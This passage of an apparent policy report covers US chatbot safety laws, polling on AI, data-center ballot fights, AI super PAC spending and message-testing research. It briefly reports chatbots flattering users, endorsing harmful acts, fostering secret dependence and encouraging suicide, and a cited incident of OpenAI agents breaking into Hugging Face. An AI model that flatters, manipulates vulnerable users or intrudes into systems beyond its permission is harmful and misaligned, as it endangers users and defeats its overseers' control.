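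In early 2026 similar chatbot bills appeared in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared them with a law Oregon had just passed and found the same structure with three changes that favored companies:

- Five of the six exempted a chatbot that is a feature of another service.
- They limited families' ability to sue, in some cases leaving all enforcement to the attorney general.
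- They applied the rules for children only when a company had strong grounds to know that a user was a minor.

The exemption for features could matter more than all the duties in a bill. The Young People's Alliance, a student organization, told Hawaii's legislature that the exemption would cover Snapchat's My AI and the Meta AI tool in Instagram, which teenagers see constantly. Another group, the Transparency Coalition, said it would also cover Gemini. A small company that sells only a companion app would not be exempt. This is close to Olson's prediction that laws would bind dedicated apps and weaken when they reached large companies.

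Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The shared wording makes coordination likely but does not prove that Google drafted the bills.

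Companies had an argument for the narrower rules on age. If a law applies whenever a company ought to have known that a user was a child, the company may check everyone's identity or study their behavior to guess their age. The limits on lawsuits are harder to defend as protection for users. The version of Hawaii's bill that legislators heard in March 2026 capped penalties at $1,000 per violation and $1 million per operator, a very small sum for a company like Google. At the same hearing, the Transparency Coalition testified that the industry had stayed neutral when California, Washington and Oregon allowed individuals to sue.

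TechNet, whose members include large AI developers, objected even to the softer bill, citing its limits on advertising and the use of personal data. The trade group NetChoice argued that the bill's definitions could cover tutoring tools and medical assistants and that its exemptions were too unclear to rely on. Hawaii enacted an amended bill in July. Colorado's House passed its bill by 40 votes to 24 (AI Law Wiki, *News April 21 2026*, 2026), a much closer vote than California's. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* lists Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska among the states that have since adopted laws.

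The provisions that survived bargaining in most states were notices that a chatbot is not human, protocols for users in crisis, and limits on sexual content for minors. Google's program for federal law, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, includes similar notices and crisis protocols, along with a ban on gamified rewards for minors. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in laws modeled on SB 243 may leave out mainstream chatbots. Independent audits, broad coverage, and rules on flattery and emotional manipulation had less success at first, but California and New York adopted several of them in the autumn of 2026, reversing some of the companies' early gains.

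### Congress

Congress has considered several bills but enacted none. Members of both parties want to protect children from chatbots, but they disagree about age checks and about how much power to leave to the states.

Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions. It would also require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to a machine, according to Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. The bill has 19 cosponsors from both parties. It moved forward in late April 2026 but was still awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June, according to ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026).

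Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced the **CHATBOT Act** as an alternative in April. It would let teenagers keep using chatbots but require companies to build "family accounts" through which parents control a child's use (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026).

In June the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which covers chatbots as well as social media, games and adult websites. Its chatbot rules are mild, and California already required about as much. The bill requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, crisis resources for minors, and a suggestion to take a break after three hours.

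In early August, the Senate Commerce Committee was considering another group of children's online safety bills, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to the committee about them (EFF, 2026). One of the bills, the SCREEN Act, would require age verification on nearly any service that hosts even one piece of sexually explicit material. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

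Preemption makes a compromise harder. One House proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require notices and break reminders and ban state laws covering the same matters. Depending on how courts read it, such a law could replace New York's 12 prohibitions with only those notices and reminders. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a weak federal law that preempted the states was "a nonstarter" for groups like his. Child-safety advocates now have state laws that preemption could override, so they can wait for Congress to propose a stronger bill.

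### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that technology companies help fund, accepts that suicides and other recent tragedies justify some regulation. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies: bans for minors, age checks for everyone, time limits and warnings about addiction. ITIF would prefer a phone or computer setting that lets a parent mark the user as a child. Apps would have to respect that setting, and nobody else would have to prove their age. ITIF also thinks a ban would deprive teenagers of chatbots that serve as tutors, coaches or therapists.

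EFF's main worry is surveillance. It says the GUARD Act's definitions could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. A person who asks a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner may not want to upload a driver's license first. But EFF does not share ITIF's enthusiasm for parental controls. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) attacks the Cruz–Schatz bill as a federal system for monitoring teenagers. Ambrose sees some flaws in the bill but praises it for letting parents customize a child's experience. The two organizations would therefore have trouble agreeing on a substitute for the bills they both oppose.

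JCOTS answers some of these objections and accepts others. It proposes that every chatbot start in a safer mode, without romance or heavy flattery, and that users create an account to change this. Children's accounts would be more restricted, and parents could loosen the settings. Adults would keep most of their choices, and companies would not need to identify everyone. JCOTS does not recommend any particular method of checking age. The weak point is that a 15-year-old can still open an account as an adult.

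ITIF also advises legislators not to "scapegoat" sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. The evidence is against this advice. The California committee cites research by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a quarrel. Users also trusted sycophantic chatbots more, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave the problem alone. These findings are a reason to regulate sycophancy, though they don't establish that it causes suicides.

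JCOTS argues against waiting until the science is settled because governments tried that with social media, and companies held the relevant data while outside researchers worked slowly. It therefore wants laws that require companies to report incidents, followed by a review after one year. This is a better response to uncertainty than a permanent ban or inaction, provided legislators are willing to repeal rules that don't work.

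Courts may settle the dispute about bans and age checks before legislators do, as they have for several state laws on social media. The Constitution protects a right to listen as well as a right to speak, so an adult could challenge a chatbot restriction even if chatbots have no rights. Rules about notices and crisis protocols interfere less with what people can read, so they are probably safer from such a challenge than S 9051's ban on flattery.

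### Protest, lawsuits or the memory of social media

Street protest explains very little of this lawmaking. New York had enacted its first AI companion law, and California's legislature had passed SB 243, before opponents of the Friend pendant gathered in Washington Square Park. Neither those protesters nor QuitGPT's organizers were campaigning for such laws. Established organizations with staff and lawyers did far more. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, turned it into a ballot measure after the veto, and negotiated with OpenAI.

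There is much stronger evidence that the lawsuits, and the deaths behind them, led to the laws. They came shortly before the main laws, which address what the families alleged. California named SB 1119 after Raine. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051, she read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died after long use of a chatbot. *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped." But Hochul was running for reelection, and politicians would rather credit a grieving mother than a lobbyist or a poll, so her words are weaker evidence than the timing and content of the laws.

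But deaths alone had not been enough to prompt such laws before. In 2023 a Belgian widow blamed a chatbot on the app Chai for her husband's suicide, and no comparable wave of laws followed. Parents had also blamed social media for their children's deaths for years while Congress and most states did nothing. Something else must explain why legislators acted on AI companions within about a year of the first prominent lawsuit.

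The memory of social media is the best candidate explanation. JCOTS explicitly draws lessons from it, and Hochul presented S 9051 as building on New York's earlier law against addictive feeds. Newsom signed the Raine law on the same day as a law against addictive social media features. The campaigners and state attorneys general were largely the same people who had taken on social media. The attorneys general had already tested consumer protection law against Meta, and they won a settlement of up to $17 billion in August 2026. With AI companions, both groups had allies, legal theories and draft language from the start.

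In the most convincing account, the deaths determined when legislators acted and what harm they addressed, while experience with social media made them unwilling to wait for better evidence or trust voluntary promises. That experience alone does not explain the timing, because legislators already had it in early 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. It also does not explain why the laws concentrate on suicide rather than, say, time taken from homework.

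Comparing states could test this account only roughly, because news of a death spreads to other states. Hawaii's mental health council supported the state's bill after hearing of cases elsewhere, and Idaho and Iowa passed laws though neither had a death as well known as Setzer's or Raine's. It would be more useful to compare countries that had similar news of the deaths but different experiences of regulating social media.

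### Why children and self-harm

Lawmakers focus on children partly because of who complains. Hardly anyone will defend a company's right to discuss suicide methods with a 14-year-old, while the adults who speak up may be defending a chatbot they love.

Laws protecting children also have legal advantages. Courts usually give legislators more room to protect minors than to restrict adults, though that room is far from unlimited. The child-safety exemption in the White House order on state AI laws gave legislatures another reason to focus their bills on minors.

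Self-harm rules are easy for major companies to follow because they already refer users in crisis to hotlines. A law requiring this mostly extends the practice to careless competitors. A rule against emotional dependence would burden companies more, because a companion that people do not miss is a worse product. It would also be harder to enforce, because an investigator can more easily check whether a chatbot offered a hotline number than whether it made someone too fond of it.

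The distribution of harm does not justify such a narrow focus on minors. JCOTS found documented cases among adults as well. In testimony in Hawaii, the Transparency Coalition cited figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. According to those figures, about 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Most ChatGPT users are adults, though the figures don't show that it caused anyone's distress.

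Some advocates have proposed broader laws. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy organization EPIC, would protect users of every age by applying product liability to chatbots. Several existing crisis protocols, including those in SB 243 and New York's first law, also cover adults, but most of the newest and strictest duties do not. S 9051, for example, offers almost no protection to a New York adult whose companion pretends to love them and urges them to keep the relationship secret, unless the company has failed to check their age.

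## What people tell pollsters about AI and how they vote on it

In October 2026, two-thirds of American adults told pollsters that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. On November 3, voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local contests. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote, only 1% named AI. These results are compatible because people can take a side on an issue without caring much about it, and can vote on it when it is directly on the ballot but ignore it when they choose a senator.

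### Which side people take

More Americans think AI is bad for society than think it is bad for their own lives. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. They split almost evenly on its effect on their own lives, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Strong opinions about its effect on society were mostly negative, with 17% calling it extremely bad and 2% extremely good.

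Most respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73%), eliminate many jobs (65%) and leave people unable to make decisions without it (62%). A third saw a high risk of human extinction (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans).

Democrats were also more likely to call AI bad for society (63%) than independents (58%) or Republicans (47%). But majorities of all three groups wanted more regulation. In ABC's full account, which WOND Radio (2026) republished, 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little. Since 51% of Republicans thought AI was good for society, some of them evidently held that view and still wanted more regulation.

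Questions about superintelligence produce similar majorities. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Voters can oppose building superintelligence and still reject a pause once somebody mentions inspectors, lost jobs or China. A CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) offered a choice closer to the one Congress faces. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations,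 and 27% wanted a pause.

Opinion is less settled on AI companions. More of Pew's respondents thought chatbots hurt lonely people than thought they helped, but over a quarter were unsure. The question covered lonely people of any age, so it doesn't measure how many people want to keep AI companions away from children. Legislators seem to think support for such a restriction is very broad, since nobody in California's Senate voted against the state's stricter companion law.

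Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median was 34%, and South Korea was at 16%. U.S. polls are therefore a poor guide to what other governments could get their voters to accept.

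### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

Two good-sized polls differ on which generation dislikes AI more. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. But Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives, found older people more hostile in September. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 56% of Americans aged 55 and over viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 46% of younger people.

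Differences in the questions' wording probably explain much of the conflict. ABC asked about AI's effect on society, while Navigator asked whether people viewed AI favorably, which may have made them think of the tools they use. Three-quarters of Navigator's respondents under 35 used AI at least once a week. A student who relies on ChatGPT for homework but expects it to take new graduates' jobs could answer ABC negatively and Navigator positively. The polls' age groups also differ, because Navigator's younger group runs up to age 54. Within that group, 58% of men viewed AI favorably, but only 36% of women did.

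Poll results also depend on how hard pollsters push people to choose. In CNBC's October poll, 63% did not want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one, so about a quarter took neither side. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a July Fox News poll in which everyone took a side, with 70% opposed to data centers and 30% in favor. Fox found more opponents, but CNBC found a wider gap between opponents and supporters, 50 points compared with 40.

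Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports a post-election survey that made 3,000 midterm voters choose between a "progressive" and a "conservative" statement. More regulation "to protect against AI's risks and threats" led by 48 points, or about 74% to 26%. Mentioning threats encourages people to want protection, and voters who were happy with the current rules had no statement to choose. ABC let people choose the current rules, and 22% did. The real majority for more regulation is probably closer to ABC's two-thirds than Navigator's three-quarters.

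A sponsor's interests are a reason to treat a poll with caution, but the results don't always favor the sponsor. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. A month earlier, only half of registered voters had said AI was moving too fast in a poll sponsored by an organization that Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI safety, had just founded. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI also ranked last among 13 issues when that poll's 1,502 respondents were asked which they cared about. Bores's group would surely have preferred AI to rank higher, which makes the result easier to believe.

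### How much people care

Estimates of how many voters care about AI run from 1% to more than half. The lowest comes from Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him calling AI "literally the bottom option". The highest come from exit polls, in which news organizations survey people who have just voted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes one, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) contrasts another with a pre-election poll by NBC News.

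| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, September | Priorities for the president and Congress, with several answers allowed | 16% named AI; 60% named the cost of living |
| Bores's organization, September | Which of 13 issues voters cared about | AI came last |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
| Exit polls, November | How much AI data centers mattered to a person's vote | More than half called them a major factor or more |
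| Cygnal, after the election | What drove a person's vote | 1% named AI |

Most of the spread comes from whether people had to rank issues or could rate each one separately. If 55 of 100 voters consider data centers a major factor in their vote, but 54 of those 55 care even more about prices, health care or Trump, a pollster who asks for ratings will report 55% and one who asks for the single biggest reason for their vote will report 1%.

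The exit polls probably overstate how much data centers mattered, because people who are asked about an issue by name tend to call it important. Cygnal's 1% probably understates it, because a voter who blames data centers for an electric bill may answer "the cost of living". Reason makes this argument about the NBC poll, in which living costs were the most common top concern.

The ranking questions are more useful for predicting how politicians will behave, because a legislator who casts an unpopular vote on AI loses only the people who care more about that vote than about everything else the legislator has done. But the numbers are rising. Navigator's 16% was up from 7% in December 2025, and hardly anyone would have named data centers as a top issue in 2024.

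### Forty of 41 local contests

Data centers are the one part of the AI industry that many Americans can vote on directly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, found that on November 3 voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

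These measures varied widely in strength. Five banned all data centers and 12 banned some, often only large ones. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a vote on any development that covers more than 50 acres or exceeds set limits on electricity and water use. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois.

The 40 results also aren't independent readings of national opinion. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests. Four of those concerned separate pieces of land in the town of Wilmington. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. Still, the opposition clearly extended beyond a few angry towns. Opponents had also won all six of the year's earlier local votes, and a Bowling Green State University poll found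 that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

Opposition came from both parties. In the *Newsweek* discussion that Mills reports on, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike on these measures. In the ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a new data center in their community.

This is how a landslide on data centers can coexist with Cygnal's 1%. A local measure covers only data centers, so a voter with even a mild opinion can act on it without giving anything up. Choosing a candidate also means choosing a party and a set of positions on taxes, immigration and abortion. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

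### Why a data center is not like a chatbot

People who dislike AI companions can choose not to use them, but a household near a data center may have to live with its noise and pay higher electricity prices even if nobody there has used ChatGPT. Voting against the data center also has no obvious downside for the household, since ChatGPT will run just as well from another county. Buchanan recalled telling focus groups that data centers support GPS and Netflix, and people replied that those services already worked fine.

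The burdens fall on one town while the benefits are spread among users everywhere, so this time Olson's logic favors the opponents. Neighbors have a lot at stake, know one another and can focus on a single project. The people who would benefit from slightly cheaper or faster AI don't know the project exists.

The reasons people give fit this account. Navigator's respondents worried most about energy use and utility bills (44%) and scarce water (38%). When Fox asked opponents for their reasons, they cited energy and water most often and dislike of AI far less often. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) also attributes the results to anger over bills and pollution, and describes Black environmental organizers who had fought such projects for years. Even people who want AI to advance may not want to live near a data center. In CNBC's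 poll, only 29% of MAGA supporters would support one within 10 miles of their home.

Feelings about AI probably still add to the opposition to data centers. Buchanan heard focus group members describe the centers as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the facilities. That seems likely, because warehouses and factories also use land and power without causing this much anger. But voting against a data center because of the water supply is not a request for safety tests on AI models.

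### What AI money bought

AI companies and their investors entered the election mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that would preempt state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI was another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public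 First $1 million, and that the company gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections.

Their largest fight was over Bores, who had helped write New York's frontier safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

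Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of campaign filings found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

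Published totals can make the industry's record look better or worse than it was. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how cryptocurrency super PACs inflate their success rates by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The largest, Fairshake, won all 74 races where its candidate was favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. But crypto groups provided about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, and $58.6 million of it went to three losing Republicans, so the combined losses mostly reflect the crypto groups' choices.

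Voters may hold AI money against the candidates it supports. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a poll that compared AI money with money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, which had become a liability in many Democratic primaries. Election results are a weak test of whether voters act on this view. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, but so did many Republicans without AI money, and voters who object to a donation may still vote for the party that took it. The safest conclusion is that AI money was not enough to save candidates in a bad year for their party.

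### Did the backlash shape the midterms?

Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats, who won control of Congress. Several races support this view. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers."

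Campaigns behaved as if the issue mattered. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) cites a count of $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, about four times what the AI super PACs spent in total. Democrats spent $234 million of that. The article also describes a post-election poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points, after neither party had led in August. Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns for clean energy and wants the new Congress to make data centers run on it, so it benefits if Democrats believe the issue won them the election.

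The evidence on the other side is stronger. Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* before the election that messages about data centers were doing badly with voters. *Reason* argues that data centers mattered, but it also reports that Democrats who featured them in advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This comparison is not a fair test, because candidates may have tried the subject in districts that were already hard to win. *Reason*'s explanation is that nearly everyone had turned against data centers, so a Democrat could no longer stand out by opposing them.

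Republicans had become more skeptical of data centers. Alexander describes a Republican Senate candidate in Michigan who supported a one-year moratorium, and a race for governor of Pennsylvania in which each candidate accused the other of being too favorable to data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, imposed stricter standards on them but lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more skeptical and won. Both results could be predicted from the candidate's party, but not from his position on data centers.

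Democrats also had other advantages. Voters in Navigator's survey favored progressive positions by wide margins on health care, tariffs and the war with Iran. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition that was united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Democrats would probably have won Congress even if data centers had not been an issue. The issue may have tipped a few close races, particularly in places like Ohio, but there is no published evidence that it decided any specific race.

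The backlash had a clearer effect on what candidates promised. By Climate Power's count, at least 14 sitting Democratic governors have acted on or proposed rules that would make data centers use clean energy and pay their own costs, and nine newly elected ones have promised something similar. Politicians can change policy because they fear an issue, even if that fear is exaggerated.

### Permission without demand

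Voters seem willing to accept most other AI rules without demanding them. Cygnal's respondents almost never named AI as the reason for their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A member of the new Congress would probably lose few votes at home by voting for outside audits of frontier models, or by quietly voting against them.

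This leaves the decision largely to whoever follows the issue closely. Companies can afford to track a bill through every committee and ask for the exemption that makes it harmless, while voters at most hear that it passed. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and its donors can easily give more. Despite its poor record in competitive races, it can still lobby, or help legislators in safe seats who will remember the favor.

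But advocates of regulation can use the same freedom, as child-safety groups did with laws on AI companions. Most people polled also support frontier safety measures, but they can't vote on them locally, where a mild preference would be enough to win. Since 49% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI, either party could still take up the cause, but neither has to worry that voters already associate it with the other.

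AI may not remain a low priority for voters. In December 2025, 32% of Navigator's respondents opposed a data center in their community, and nine months later 58% did. Visible buildings and rising electric bills caused that change. An accident involving a frontier model could have a similar effect, and polls taken before it would give little warning. A better early sign of real voter demand would be a legislator losing a primary over a vote on frontier safety in a year when the rest of the party did well.

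## Experiments on whether concern about one AI harm spreads to others

Frontier safety measures would have a better chance if voters who are angry about chatbots and children also demanded them. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether concern spreads this way, by making some people more concerned about children's chatbots and then measuring their support for frontier rules. Researchers have tested the reverse and have compared messages about different harms.

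### Three hypotheses

Suppose 60% of people support outside audits of frontier models, and researchers show a random half of a sample a news story about a teenager who died after long use of a chatbot. Spillover would raise support for audits in that half, perhaps to 65%. Crowding out would lower it, perhaps to 55%, because readers would now see child safety as the real AI problem and catastrophe as a distraction. If the two issues are independent, support would stay at 60%.

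People who follow AI policy disagree about whether concern about one AI harm will spread to others. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* quotes Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, who says the focus on children has "caused safety to become a conversation in AI". He and Max Tegmark hope that safety tests meant to protect children will also help against wider dangers. In the same article, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries about a patchwork of laws that each target a different risk.

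The AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects narrow laws to cause crowding out. In *AI & Child Safety*, he argues that age checks and special modes for children would use up the political momentum that a child's death creates. They would also let a developer blame the next death on careless parents or a child who lied about their age. Companies therefore have good reason to favor such laws.

Weiss mostly discusses public alarm, while Leicht discusses what happens once a law passes. Both could be right, because a death might raise interest in all kinds of AI rules and a narrow law might then end that interest. Crowding out could also happen in a legislature without any change in public opinion, since a committee that spends its spring on chatbots has less time for frontier models.

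### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best experiments on this subject tested the opposite worry, that warnings about human extinction make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

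Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

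| Effect of existential headlines, compared with no headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Bold figures remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so without a correction they could expect three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

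The existential headlines made extinction seem a little more plausible. In Study 1, they also made immediate harms seem more plausible, a small spillover. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger Study 3.

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result in support of a general rule that fears about AI reinforce each other. The result doesn't support so broad a rule, because Hoes and Gilardi tested whether concern spreads from catastrophe to present harms. Campaigners need it to spread the other way, and the effect could easily differ in that direction. Someone who believes AI might escape human control will easily believe it can also spread lies. But someone who reads about a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal boy may conclude that the product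 was badly made, which is no reason to think a better one could help build a biological weapon.

Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so they could have tested whether this affected concern about existential risk, but their article focuses on the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Its main results concern beliefs about harm rather than support for laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments do not settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

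### Moving people from present harms to catastrophe

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested almost exactly the sequence of messages that campaigners hope will work. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

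In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them.

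Both rounds began with present harms, so the first round should have worked better if concern spread easily from one harm to another. Talking about children and jobs apparently did not make catastrophe believable to conservatives, whereas an actual incident involving a frontier model did. But first-round participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for testing and incident reports even if concern about present harms doesn't spread to catastrophe.

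This evidence is only suggestive, because there was no control group and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, and added an admission that the dangers sounded like a Hollywood movie.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend that campaigners talk about everyday harms instead of extinction. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

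The ranking doesn't measure how much any message moves people, because a forced choice produces a winner even if every message is useless. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for measures against AI risks generally, but they did not test whether people who prefer the message about children become more favorable to measures against other risks. Their focus groups suggest one obstacle, which is that participants cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

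Online searches provide some evidence that attention to one AI harm spreads to others. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero, even after famous warnings about extinction, until the press covered suicides linked to chatbots in late August 2025. But many of those searchers may have wanted to know about rules for chatbots, in which case their attention had not spread to other harms.

Direct discussion of catastrophe can also change minds when people are willing to listen at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before a Harvard talk to 70% afterward. Those least familiar with the subject changed their estimates the most. But people who attend such a talk are unusual, and their starting estimate of 50% is much higher than most of the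 public would give.

### Messengers and party cues

The first round of the Engagious tests suggests that AI executives are poor messengers to conservatives. There is little other evidence on who should deliver a warning. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. They tested quotations from five well-known people. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man, and 32% with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

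The survey left out the speakers' names, so it measured only the appeal of their words. The pope's statement was also the hardest to object to. Hawley's might have done better among Republicans and worse among Democrats if respondents had known it was his.

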